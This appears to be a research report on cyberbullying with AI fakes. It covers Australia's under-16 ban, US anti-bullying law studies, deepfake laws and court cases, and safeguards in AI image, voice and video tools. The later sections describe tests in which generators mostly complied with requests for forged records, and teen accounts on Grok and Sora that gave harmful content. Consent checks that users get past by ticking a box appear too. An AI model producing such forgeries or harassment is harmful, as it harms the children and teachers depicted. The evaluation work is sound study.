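Lu and colleagues had a language model write replies for the targets of bullying to send. Three young adults compared these with the adolescents' real replies in 100 conversations, without knowing which were which. They judged the AI replies more helpful in 80 percent of cases, for instance in calming things down, but thought the real ones sounded much more natural.

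The 80 percent result is weaker evidence than it appears. The three judges often disagreed at first and reached near-complete agreement only after four meetings, so their verdict is closer to one shared opinion than three separate ones. At least 59 of the 100 conversations came from the detector, and most of its alarms had been false in the earlier test, so many of the conversations may not have contained harassment. Nobody sent any of the replies to a bully, and classmates might mock a girl who suddenly writes like a chatbot.

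### Australia's under-16 account ban

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. eSafety, which enforces the law, considers that it covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The list doesn't include messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and children can still view some of the listed platforms without logging in. The law doesn't punish children or their parents.

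The Prime Minister of Australia's *4.7 million accounts deactivated, removed or restricted* gives the early total for all platforms. Meta (2026) reported removing more than 750,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram by June 30, including over 500,000 before the law took effect. iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reports the company's figure for the end of the first year. These totals don't show how many children left, because a child can have several accounts, including unused ones, and can open a new one.

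Surveys of children show a smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave shortly before the ban and about three months after it began.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | November–December 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on any restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
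| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Used any restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The fall for Instagram was small enough to be chance. The survey has no comparison group, and some children may have concealed accounts they weren't supposed to have, which would make the ban look more effective than it was. On the other hand, the same children were a few months older at the follow-up, and more of them would normally have had accounts by then.

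Most children who kept their accounts hadn't needed to get around an age check. Half said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said it had estimated their age wrongly. Thirty-seven percent had listed their age as 16 or above. Fewer had used a VPN, which can hide the country a person is in, or had a parent's help.

A separate study of more than 400 young social media users found "insufficient evidence" that the law had substantially changed how much under-16s used social media, according to The News International. Some used accounts registered to older people, opened fake ones or browsed privately. The results are compatible with eSafety's, because a child who loses an account can keep watching without one.

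In March the regulator said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for failing to comply, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Fines can reach 49.5 million Australian dollars, and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum. Meta's totals suggest that enforcement became stricter in the second half of the year, so the survey from March and April may understate the ban's current effect.

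### Whether the ban reduced cyberbullying

Reducing cyberbullying was one of the main reasons for the ban, but the available figures show no fall. Complaints about cyberbullying on the banned platforms were 26 percent higher in January 2026 than in January 2025, according to internal eSafety documents reported by Digital Journal. In June, Michael West Media's *‘A bit messy’* (2026) reported little sign of a fall in cyberbullying or image-based abuse, and a helpline operator said the pattern of calls was much the same as before.

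The rise in complaints doesn't show that the ban made things worse. A national debate about online harm may have led more parents to complain, and complaints may have been rising already. The three-month survey can't settle the question because it measured only online harms related to control over one's own use, such as losing sleep to be online. eSafety left wider harms to its next survey, planned for June and July.

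Any effect in the first months would have been hard to detect. The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, and social media accounted for almost half of the most recent incidents among 13- to 15-year-olds. If closing accounts prevented all the social media bullying of those children, and none of it moved elsewhere, cyberbullying in this age group would fall by about a tenth, which would take the Australian yearly rate from 38 percent to about 34 percent. A survey of 803 children could easily miss a drop of that size.

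Some of it probably moved elsewhere. Children in the survey used messaging platforms and online games more often than before, and more of them used Pinterest and BeReal, which aren't on eSafety's list. eSafety's report quotes a parent whose daughter swapped phone numbers with her friends before the ban and set up a WhatsApp group. A fake sent to that group would be harder for a platform to find than one posted on TikTok.

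The ban also does little for a target who has no account, because older students can still post a fake of her. She may hear about it later than others and be unable to see or report it herself. The share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 percent. eSafety warns that this could make it harder for children to get help. A girl who finds a fake of herself through an account her parents don't know about has an extra reason to keep quiet.

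The larger surveys could give a clearer answer with a difference-in-differences comparison of children just under and just over 16. The comparison would be imperfect because 16-year-olds have friends who lost their accounts. The surveys would also need to ask about the past month or so, because a question about the past year, asked in June 2026, would cover about as much time before the ban as after it.

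## Laws against cyberbullying and against AI fakes

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s is only a year old, but US states have had laws against bullying for more than two decades, long enough for researchers to compare students before and after a law took effect. Their data end in 2019 or earlier, so the results concern rumors, insults and edited photos. Newer laws cover some AI fakes, but nobody seems to have measured the effects of those laws.

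### How researchers compare states

A typical anti-bullying law requires school districts to write a policy that defines bullying and explains how students can report it and how staff will investigate and punish it. *Anti-Bullying Laws and Weight-Based Disparities in Suicidality* (Churchill, Gyawali and Sabia, 2024) dates the first of these laws to 2001, in Louisiana, and the last to 2015, in Montana. Because states adopted the laws in different years, researchers can compare them using difference-in-differences. Most use the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the CDC's questionnaire for high school students, usually given every two years.

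Comparisons between states can mislead researchers because states adopted their laws in different years. For example, if every law cut bullying by 1 percentage point for every four years in force, and one state acted in 2005 and another in 2011, bullying would fall by 1 point in both states between 2011 and 2015. A researcher using the first state as the comparison would conclude that the second state's law did nothing. Churchill and colleagues repeated their analysis with a newer method that avoids this problem and got similar results. They also found no sign that states about to adopt a law were already following a different trend.

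The survey began asking about bullying at school in 2009, when 31 states already had a law. Those states have no answers from before their laws, so estimates of the laws' effect on bullying depend on the states that passed laws later.

### Bullying and suicidal behavior

The simplest evaluation, *Associations Between Antibullying Policies and Bullying in 25 States* (Hatzenbuehler, Schwab-Reese and colleagues, 2015), compared states at a single point in time. It used the 2011 answers of 63,635 students and a US Department of Education list of 16 components that an anti-bullying law can have. In states whose law had at least one component, the odds of being bullied were 24 percent lower (95 percent interval 15 to 32) and the odds of being cyberbullied were 20 percent lower (9 to 29) than in states whose law had none. If 160 of every 1,000 students would otherwise report cyberbullying, 20 percent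 lower odds means about 28 fewer. But states with such laws may differ in other ways, such as school funding, and a single survey can't show whether bullying was already lower there before the law.

*Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors among Teenagers* (Rees, Sabia and Kumpas, 2022) similarly found, using difference-in-differences, that the laws reduced bullying, depression and suicidal thoughts. The effects were largest among girls and among teenagers who identify as lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning. The suicide rate of girls aged 14 to 18 fell by 13 to 16 percent.

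An earlier version of the same research, *The Effect of Anti-Bullying Laws on Youth Suicides* (Kumpas, Rees and Sabia, 2019), estimated the fall in girls' suicides at 8 to 12 percent, or one fewer death a year for every 210,000 to 290,000 girls. It found little evidence of any effect on boys' suicides. To test whether something other than the laws explained the result, the researchers looked at women aged 19 to 23, most of whom had left school, and at teenagers' deaths from other causes. Both checks supported the laws as the explanation.

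An effect on suicide this large is still hard to explain through bullying alone. In the 2019 version, the share of students who reported being bullied at school fell by about 2 percentage points. If this caused a 13 percent fall in girls' suicides, the 2 in 100 girls who were no longer bullied must have accounted for at least 13 percent of the deaths. Their risk would have been about seven times that of other girls. The laws may also have made bullying milder for others or led staff to notice girls in distress. If they did neither, the estimate is probably too high.

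Other benefits were limited to particular groups. Churchill and colleagues found that suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts fell by 6 to 19 percent among overweight and obese students after a law, with no significant change among students of healthy weight. Cyberbullying fell most among overweight and obese girls, by 12 percent according to UMass Amherst. *Anti-Bullying Laws and Youth Risky Health Behaviors* (Muratori and Sabia, 2020) estimates that bullying at school fell by 9 to 12 percent. It found little change in smoking, binge drinking, marijuana use or risky sex for the average student, though binge drinking fell among lesbian, gay, bisexual and questioning students.

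The economist Joseph Sabia is an author of every difference-in-differences study described so far, and the studies all use the same survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

### When the law names cyberbullying

South Carolina extended its bullying law to electronic communication in 2006, and nearly every other state followed within a decade. Evidence about these provisions is mixed. *The impact of online toxicity on the school ecosystem*, a research review, cites one study in which high school students in states with such provisions were only about 1 percent less likely to report cyberbullying.

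*Heterogeneous impact of anti-bullying laws on school bullying in the State* (Ahmadiani, Valizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the economist Dimitrios Nikolaou found up to 8.4 percent fewer reported bullying incidents at schools in states with anti-bullying laws than at schools elsewhere. In another study, Nikolaou used cyberbullying laws to estimate how much cyberbullying harms students. He estimated that being cyberbullied raises the chance of suicidal thoughts by 14.5 percentage points and of suicide attempts by 8.7 points. For example, a law that lowered cyberbullying by 1 percentage point and suicidal thoughts by 0.145 points would imply the 14.5-point effect, provided the law affected suicidal thoughts only through cyberbullying.

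Muratori and Sabia doubt the assumption behind this calculation. A cyberbullying law may also lead parents and teachers to watch students more closely and get them help, which would reduce suicidal thoughts even if cyberbullying stayed the same. Nikolaou's method would count that benefit as an effect of the fall in cyberbullying, and so overstate the harm cyberbullying does.

Dasgupta (2016), in *Youth Response to State Cyberbullying Laws*, found that after a state passed a cyberbullying law, students were 12 percent more likely to report being bullied at school, 11 percent more likely to report being threatened with a weapon there and 17 percent more likely to report feeling unsafe going to school. Reports of electronic bullying also rose more in nine jurisdictions with new laws than in Alaska and Montana, the only two without one.

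Dasgupta suggests that the laws encouraged victims to speak up, citing slightly better grades and no increase in suicidal thoughts. But the survey is anonymous, so reporting bullying there is very different from telling a teacher. A law could still change the answers by teaching students to call what happened to them bullying. The result for bullying is also fragile, because it comes from three rounds of the survey and appeared only when Dasgupta controlled for many other state differences.

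Ahmadiani and colleagues think the findings conflict partly because Dasgupta treated all laws alike, while Sabia and a colleague accounted for how strict they were. *Do Anti-Bullying Laws Reduce Youth Violence?* (2015) found that strict and comprehensive district policies were associated with 8 to 12 percent less bullying.

Ahmadiani's team studied Georgia, which toughened its anti-bullying law in 2010 and extended it in 2015 to cyberbullying that happens off campus. They credit the 2015 law with reducing bullying by 10 to 20 percentage points. In the raw figures, 16 percent of students reported being bullied before the 2010 law took effect, 22 percent between the two laws and 20 percent after the second. The 2015 law could have prevented much more bullying than that 2-point fall suggests if bullying would otherwise have risen sharply, but the study has no comparison state to show that it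 would have. The survey question also changed when the second law took effect in 2015, from whether students agreed that others had bullied them to how often it had happened.

### Duties on schools and criminal penalties

Economists often describe deterrence as the chance of being caught multiplied by the punishment. Criminal penalties increase the punishment, while duties on schools mainly increase the chance of being caught, because more staff know what to look for and where to send a report. If the boy who made the stolen-money picture thinks nobody can trace his anonymous account, a heavier penalty will hardly worry him. He has more reason to worry if the school routinely asks everyone in a chat who sent them a picture.

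The evidence supports duties on schools more than criminal penalties. Hatzenbuehler and colleagues found that three components of state laws, none of them a punishment, were associated with lower odds of both bullying and cyberbullying: a statement of the law's scope, a description of the banned behavior, and a requirement that districts write and carry out their own policies. Dasgupta found that the increase in reported violence was clearest in states with criminal penalties, which could mean that those laws made more victims willing to report violence or that they provoked more of it.

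In *Deterring Teen Bullying*, Patchin and Hinduja (2018) surveyed about 1,000 students at two middle schools on how likely they thought different authorities were to punish them. The threat of punishment by parents or the school deterred them more than the threat of punishment by the police. Two schools are a small sample for conclusions about criminal law, and the survey couldn't show how students would react to an actual arrest. But the result makes sense for fourteen-year-olds, who see their parents every evening and may never have spoken to a police officer.

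Criminal penalties may also discourage reports. Dasgupta cites research suggesting that laws requiring arrests for domestic violence increased killings by partners, possibly because victims feared reprisals and stopped calling the police. A girl who shares a daily class with the boy she would report has a similar reason to keep quiet. Some students in the RAND survey already stayed silent about threats to avoid getting anyone in trouble.

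### Which fakes the law covers

US federal law on deepfakes has focused mostly on sexual images. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the 2025 law's two main changes were to make it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, real or forged, and to require platforms to remove them. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a digital forgery as an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person that looks authentic to a reasonable viewer. Neither a cloned voice nor a picture of a clothed girl with her hand in a bag can meet that definition.

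Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC takes complaints about platforms that haven't done so. The table shows which laws might help the target of a non-sexual fake instead.

| Form of fake | Take It Down Act | Illinois school bullying law | Other laws that may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humiliation | Intimate images only | Yes, if it seriously affects a student | Harassment |
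| Impersonation | Intimate images only | Yes, if it seriously affects a student | Online impersonation |
| False evidence | Intimate images only | Yes, if it seriously affects a student | Forgery, defamation |
| Fake threat | Intimate images only | Yes, if it seriously affects a student | Threats, false alarms |

The laws in the last column vary by state and usually require proof of what the maker intended. California, for example, makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online without their consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. That could cover a convincing account in a teacher's name but probably not an obvious joke. A defamation lawsuit could address false evidence, but the family would first have to find out whom to sue.

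### What Illinois requires

Illinois added AI fakes to the bullying law that its schools already follow. Since July 1, 2026, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0338*, cyberbullying includes "the posting or distribution of an unauthorized digital replica by electronic means". A replica is unauthorized if the person it depicts didn't consent. The legislature's record of the bill, *HB3851*, indicates that a Senate committee added the word "unauthorized", so the bill no longer covers a clip of a friend who consented.

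The posting must also do one of four things to a student, or be reasonably likely to:

- put the student in reasonable fear of harm to themselves or their property
- substantially damage their physical or mental health
- substantially interfere with their academic performance
- substantially interfere with their ability to take part in school activities

The conduct has to be "severe or pervasive", so the law doesn't require repetition, and the boy's single upload could count. Classmates who pass the picture on are distributing it, so the definition could cover them too. It doesn't cover a student who makes a fake and shows it to nobody. The law applies only to conduct directed toward students, so a school would have to punish a student who mocks a teacher or makes a fake of the principal under other rules.

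The definition of a digital replica comes from another Illinois statute, the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, which governs contracts over people's voices and images. Schools may therefore have to decide whether a crude face swap meets a definition that legislators wrote with performers in mind.

When a student posts from home on a personal phone, the law applies only if someone reports it to the school and the bullying substantially disrupts school. Schools don't have to monitor students' accounts. Once the school learns that students are involved, it must

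- try to reach the parents of every student involved within 24 hours
- make all reasonable efforts to finish investigating within 10 school days
- tell the target about counseling and other support
- offer a way to report anonymously, without formally disciplining anyone on the basis of an anonymous report alone

Under the 24-hour rule, the parents of the girl in the stolen-money picture should hear from the school soon after the deputy head questions her. The boy's parents won't hear until the school identifies him. The policy must also set consequences for students who bully someone by falsely accusing them of bullying, which would cover a faked clip of a classmate tripping a younger child.

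Each school district and each charter or secular private school must file its policy with the State Board of Education and review it every two years. Enforcement is mild. If a school hasn't filed two weeks after a written request, the board publishes its name. Taxay (2026) reported in July that the board must also write statewide guidance on AI in schools, and that administrators hoped the new law would give them clearer language for policies and conversations with families.

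The law could also produce the first official count of fakes. Schools must send the state a record of every verified bullying allegation each year, through the 2030–31 school year. The law doesn't require them to note whether a digital replica was involved, but the board writes the reporting rules and could add the question. Researchers could see how often Illinois schools verify bullying that involves a fake, though they couldn't compare that figure with other states' unless those states collected the same data.

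### Forgery, likeness and removal rights

Pennsylvania's 2025 digital forgery act makes it a crime to create and distribute a realistic fake of someone's voice or appearance with intent to defraud or injure them. The offense is a misdemeanor, or a felony if the purpose is fraud, coercion or theft. A fake picture made to get a classmate expelled would seem to fit, because the maker wants people to believe it and wants her to suffer. A student who fakes a video of a teacher dancing would have a good argument that he intended neither fraud nor injury. The act also protects adults, whom the definition in the Illinois school law doesn't cover.

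Denmark's government proposed a different approach in 2025, an addition to copyright law that would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice. The proposal exempts parody and satire. The target would not have to prove that the maker meant harm, so it is a better fit for a clip made as a joke. It would do less for a student whose classmates keep insulting them about the clip after it is removed.

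The European Commission's 2026 action plan against cyberbullying encourages EU countries to coordinate their policies and proposes an app through which children could report cyberbullying to a national helpline. The app would help students who don't know whom to tell. The plan isn't a law, so it creates no new offense, and platforms' duties to remove posts still come from existing EU and national law.

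### Asking a regulator to remove a post

In Australia, children can get harmful material removed without a court or a criminal charge. Under the Online Safety Act, eSafety can order its removal if an ordinary reasonable person would think it was likely intended to affect a particular Australian child and likely to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate that child.

This test suits fakes well because it concerns the effect on the child. The girl wouldn't have to prove the picture was false, and a clip that nobody believes could still qualify as seriously humiliating. The test for adults, including teachers, is harder to meet. The material must be likely intended to cause serious harm and must also be menacing, harassing or offensive, so many slander pages probably fall short.

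The child, a parent or another authorized adult first reports the post to the platform. If it is still up after 48 hours, they can complain to eSafety, which can order the platform to remove it, normally within 24 hours. eSafety can also order the person who posted it to take it down, stop posting such material about the child and apologize. A platform that ignores a removal order risks a financial penalty.

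Complaints about the cyberbullying of children rose from about 540 in 2019 to nearly 3,000 in 2024. Most never lead to a formal order, because eSafety usually asks the platform informally first, and platforms often comply. The number of orders is therefore a poor measure of how well the scheme works. No published evaluation seems to have followed the children to find out whether the bullying continued.

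The formal steps can take three days even if eSafety acts immediately, so the scheme is better suited to accounts that keep posting, or copies that resurface months later, than to a picture that spreads in an evening. The scheme also can't remove copies that students have already saved to their phones.

### Speech outside school

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what public schools can punish, especially when students post from home. Under *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), a school can discipline a student for speech that substantially disrupts school or invades the rights of others. *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021) dealt with off-campus speech. A girl who hadn't made the varsity cheerleading squad posted a vulgar complaint about school and cheerleading on Snapchat one weekend, and the school suspended her from the junior varsity squad for a year. The Supreme Court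 ruled 8–1 in her favor.

The justices reasoned that parents, not schools, are usually responsible for what children say outside school, and that a school with power over speech both on and off campus could control everything a student says all day. But they said a school may have an interest in regulating serious bullying or harassment of particular people, and threats against teachers or students. The boy who posted the stolen-money picture singled out a classmate, while the girl had insulted an institution, so his school has a much stronger case for punishing him.

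An earlier case involved a fake made without AI. In *Kowalski v. Berkeley County Schools* (2011), a West Virginia student created a web page ridiculing a classmate, and another student added photos of the classmate edited to suggest that she had a sexually transmitted disease. A federal appeals court upheld the page creator's suspension, although she had made the page at home.

Fakes of school staff have more free speech protection. In *J.S. v. Blue Mountain School District* (2011), an eighth grader in Pennsylvania made a crude fake MySpace profile of her principal, and the school suspended her for ten days. Another appeals court ruled against the school, partly because the profile was so outrageous that nobody took it seriously. That ruling also applies in Malvern, where the superintendent cited free speech to explain the limited punishment for the Great Valley accounts.

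The reasoning in *J.S.* helps students less as fakes improve. A profile full of absurd boasts is plainly a joke, but a cloned recording of a principal insulting Black students isn't, even if the student who made it intended satire. A visible label such as "parody" would help the student's case, but cropping or re-recording the clip can remove it. Courts would also have to consider disruption, which a school would find easy to prove if it received hundreds of angry calls about a fake.

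These limits apply to public schools and other parts of government. Private schools and platforms can set their own rules, and other countries have different limits. In England, for example, the law lets head teachers discipline pupils for some behavior outside school.

### Laws that are too broad, and threats

Courts can strike down cyberbullying laws that are too broad. Albany County in New York made cyberbullying a crime in 2010, defining it to include electronic communications sent with intent to "harass, annoy, threaten, abuse, taunt, intimidate, torment, humiliate" or otherwise inflict significant emotional harm. Prosecutors charged a 16-year-old who had anonymously posted classmates' photos on Facebook with sexual comments. In *People v. Marquan M.* (2014), the state's highest court struck the law down, although the county offered to read it more narrowly. The law wasn't limited to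 children, and as written, an adult could have committed a crime by sending an email meant to annoy someone.

North Carolina's highest court reached a similar result in *State v. Bishop* (2016). It struck down a ban on posting private, personal or sexual information about a minor with intent to intimidate or torment them, partly because almost any fact about a person could be "personal". A law against AI fakes can be narrower by requiring a realistic imitation, a real person who didn't consent and serious harm. Each condition makes the law easier to defend but also excludes more fakes, as a realism requirement would exclude cruel cartoons.

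In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in criminal threat cases must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the sender knew there was a substantial risk that others would see the message as a threat of violence and sent it anyway. The case concerned a man who had sent hundreds of unwanted messages to a singer.

Suppose a student makes a video of a classmate waving a gun outside school and sends it to one friend who knows it's a joke. If the friend posts it to the whole year group, the friend may have been reckless, while the student who made it may not have been. It would be much harder to excuse the student for sending it straight to the year group. The recklessness requirement applies to criminal convictions, not to a school's first response to a threat.

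### Whether to prosecute students

The case for criminal laws is strongest when a fake could ruin someone. The students who made the Carmel videos, for example, had allegedly broken no law. Police also usually have no basis for requesting account records unless there is a possible crime. Supporters can also argue that a target deserves the same protection whether the person who framed her is 15 or 35.

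On the other hand, the students who make fakes are often young, and some misjudge a joke. A criminal case can outlast the friendships involved, and a record can show up when a student applies for jobs. Police may also arrest the wrong child, as with the 13-year-old in Florida whose classmate impersonated her. The survey by Patchin and Hinduja suggests that the extra deterrence is small.

Legislators can meet some of these objections by narrowing the offense to threats and convincing false evidence, and by keeping children out of court where possible. Pennsylvania already requires the authorities to consider a diversion program first when a juvenile is charged with cyber harassment of a child. The program can include lessons on cyber harassment, and a student who completes it can have the record expunged. Such a law gives the police a reason to trace an account without making a conviction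 likely. Diversion wouldn't satisfy a family that wants the maker punished, and it still depends on the target being willing to involve the police.

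## Safeguards built into AI models and apps

Schools, platforms and courts deal with a fake after somebody has made it. The company whose software makes the fake can act earlier and with more information. A moderator who looks at the stolen-money picture sees a girl with her hand in a bag, but the image generator received her photo with an instruction to show her stealing. The company can act when a student signs up, uploads a face or voice, or asks for a scene. It can also check the result, mark the file, and keep records that show who made it.

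### Age checks at sign-up

Age checks let a company turn away young children and apply stricter limits to teenagers. Students make most school fakes, so in principle these checks could reduce all four forms: humiliation, impersonation, false evidence and fake threats. They can do so only if the company knows users' ages and the limits work.

*AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, examined Grok, the chatbot and image generator of Elon Musk's company xAI. Testers used accounts for ages 13 to 17 between November 2025 and January 2026. xAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission for users up to 17, but the website didn't ask for an age, and the app accepted whatever age the user gave. Grok also didn't adjust its responses when testers mentioned their classes or parents.

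With the age set to 14 and "Kids Mode" switched on, Grok still supplied a derogatory joke about obese people on request and advised one tester on how to make teachers cry. *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content* (2025), by the campaign group Ekō, reports that teen accounts on Sora, OpenAI's video app, could generate role-played school shootings, which is roughly what a student staging a threat would need. These tests don't measure how often the apps produce such content, and xAI may have changed Grok since. Still, both apps had a teenager's age on file, so a better age check would not have fixed the problem.

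The age of the person in the picture may matter more than the user's age. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, says that software looked for minors in uploaded images and applied tighter limits when it found one, whoever the user was. This protects a 14-year-old in a picture uploaded by an 18-year-old, but it gives no extra protection to a teacher, and software that guesses age from a face will misjudge some 17-year-olds.

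Parents can also control access to image generation in a teenager's ChatGPT account. According to Common Sense Media's *Report Finds ChatGPT and Sora Pose Risks to Teens Despite Safety Features* (2025), this works only if parents know about the setting, link the accounts and get the teenager's permission.

### Consent to use a face or voice

A consent check establishes whether the person in a fake agreed to it. It could stop every type of fake that uses a real person's likeness, including a threat in a classmate's voice, because hardly any target would agree. The weakest version is a box that the uploader ticks to say the other person agreed, so a student using a stolen photo can get past it by lying.

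Sora had a stronger safeguard at its launch in September 2025, when OpenAI blocked videos of real people unless they had recorded their own face and voice as a "cameo", which it later renamed a "character". According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), the person decided who could use the character and could withdraw permission at any time. They could see every video that included it, even other users' unpublished drafts, and could turn on a setting that limited embarrassing scenes.

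This system required consent from the person depicted, but not for each scene. Common Sense Media warned that once teenagers shared a cameo, friends could put them in situations they had never agreed to. The setting against embarrassing scenes was optional, so a girl had to expect abuse to think of using it. If she shared a cameo with a friend and they later fell out, the friend could still use it unless she remembered to withdraw it.

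OpenAI later relaxed the rule. By March 2026, users could upload photos of family and friends after declaring that those people had consented. OpenAI applied stricter checks to these videos than to characters, and stricter ones again to photos of children and people who looked young. It described this arrangement on March 23 and announced the next day that it was closing the app, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Sora shut down on April 26. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures on how often the consent system prevented misuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes current checks on the request, the uploaded photo and the finished picture, but no step at which the person in the photo gives permission.

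Voice cloning has the same weakness. In March 2025 the US product-testing organization Consumer Reports published a test of six services in which researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. Four services, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, required only a ticked box or a similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript required a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI also had somewhat better protection, though neither was foolproof. Consumer Reports asked companies to add a technical check that the speaker has agreed (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*).

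The test is 21 months old, and the services may have improved since. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that the sample was small, that the study relied partly on companies' own statements and that some companies didn't respond. The result still matters for schools because a principal's voice is easy to find in a recorded speech, and a student who wants to misuse it won't hesitate to tick a box.

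Companies designed many voice safeguards to prevent fraud. One blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*, but a middle school principal won't be on that list. Requiring speakers to record a consent statement would protect principals as well as public figures. Recording it would take an honest user about a minute, but the requirement would exclude people who want to recreate the voice of a relative who has died.

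### Refusing a request

OpenAI's rules already forbid most school fakes. Its *Usage policies* prohibit using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The company also bans harassment, defamation and impersonation, and its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* prohibits shaming minors for their body type or appearance. The stolen-money picture breaks the likeness rule. The clip of the boy crying in a nappy is obviously fake, so a moderator would have to decide whether it is harassment.

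Rules stop a fake only if software enforces them, and the earliest way to do that is for the model to refuse the request before producing anything. Refusal could work for any of the four forms, but it is most promising for false evidence and fake threats, because the student usually has to describe the theft, the slur or the gun in the request.

Image generators rarely refuse requests for pictures that cause harm through their use, such as forged records, simulated app screens and false official notices. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 669 such requests to each of 11 generators from companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI. On average, the generators refused 2.45 percent, or about 16 requests. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 36 requests, and Wan 2.7 Image the fewest, at three.

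Most of the resulting pictures also achieved the harmful purpose of the request. Three AI models scored how fully each picture did so, and the average was 4.46 out of 5. Their scores agreed closely with people's ratings of 300 pictures. Fabricated evidence scored lowest, at 3.57. In a separate comparison, people rated pictures as more useful for the harmful purpose than text versions of the same content. The gap was widest for fabricated evidence and simulated screens, the types closest to a false accusation and a forged chat.

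Zhu and colleagues had five reviewers confirm that each request stated a clear harmful objective, so these requests should be easier for software to recognize than a student's "make her look guilty lol". But they were written descriptions, and a student who uploads a photo of a real child could trigger extra checks.

OpenAI's own figures look much better. The company tested its full set of checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The table gives the results for one of the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5. The last column shows the forbidden pictures that got through as a share of all prompts that ended in either a block or a forbidden picture.

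| Type of prompt | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6% |
| Other, including compromising depictions of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |

The checks worked best on sexual content, which is the easiest to recognize from the picture. The share that got through was about ten times as large for abuse, but the published percentages could reflect as few as two forbidden pictures among 118 prompts, so the true difference could be much smaller. The difference between sexual content and wrongdoing is based on more cases. The last column also counts every block as correct, which makes the checks look better than they were if some blocked prompts were harmless. OpenAI has since published a card for a newer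 version, Images 2.6, according to its *Deployment safety* page.

In the same test, the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, produced 1.64 percent forbidden pictures overall. That is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' test, in which GPT Image 2 accepted nearly 95 percent of the requests. OpenAI tested the whole ChatGPT system, which may have more checks than the model that Zhu and colleagues used. The two tests also judged pictures differently. Zhu and colleagues told their AI judges what kind of harm each request was meant to serve. OpenAI used an automated grader to decide which pictures broke the company's own policy, and it classed three quarters of the outcomes as harmless. A grader that isn't told what a forged record is for may class it as harmless.

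No published 2026 test seems to have examined whether image, video or voice tools will help a user bully a particular classmate. The closest is *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a chatbot benchmark in which a simulated child asks about revenge, or about scaring or embarrassing someone. Chatbots can recognize the motive more easily in such conversations, because a child who types "I want everyone to laugh at him" has stated it.

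### Screening the finished picture

Output screening checks the result before the user sees it. It can stop the same kinds of fakes that refusing a request can, and it can also catch a harmful picture that came from an innocent-sounding request. It has less information if it checks only the picture.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless pictures of the same kinds. The table compares four of the ten setups they tried.

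| Screening method | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture and request | 43.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, with a general safety policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, with separate questions for each kind of harm | 90.8% | 0% |

Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, caught almost three times as many pictures when it was also given the request. Tool makers have this advantage over social media platforms, which receive only the picture. For each kind of harm, the most successful method checked whether the picture had the relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, whether the picture helped cause it, and whether anything in the picture neutralized it. This method averaged 1.57 model calls per picture instead of one, so cost is a weak reason not to use something similar.

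Even with no false alarms among 200 harmless pictures, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent. The harmful pictures were also clear cases that people had already agreed on, so the result is weak evidence about pictures that two classmates would disagree on.

### When harm depends on the relationship

Sexual images of children are forbidden no matter who asks for them or why. OpenAI bans users who try to make them and reports those users to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Software can recognize most of these images from their content, but there is no equivalent test for non-sexual fakes.

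Suppose two students upload the same photo of a boy called Sam and ask for the same clip of him crying in a nappy. One is his best friend, making a birthday video that Sam will love. The other has mocked him since September. Software that sees only the request and the clip has to allow both requests or refuse both. A better model wouldn't help, because nothing in the request or the clip distinguishes the two cases.

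OpenAI acknowledged this in the Sora 2 card, writing that some misuse is "more contextual" and takes additional information to judge. The card gives test results for sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism, but none for harassment or impersonation, although the company's rules banned both.

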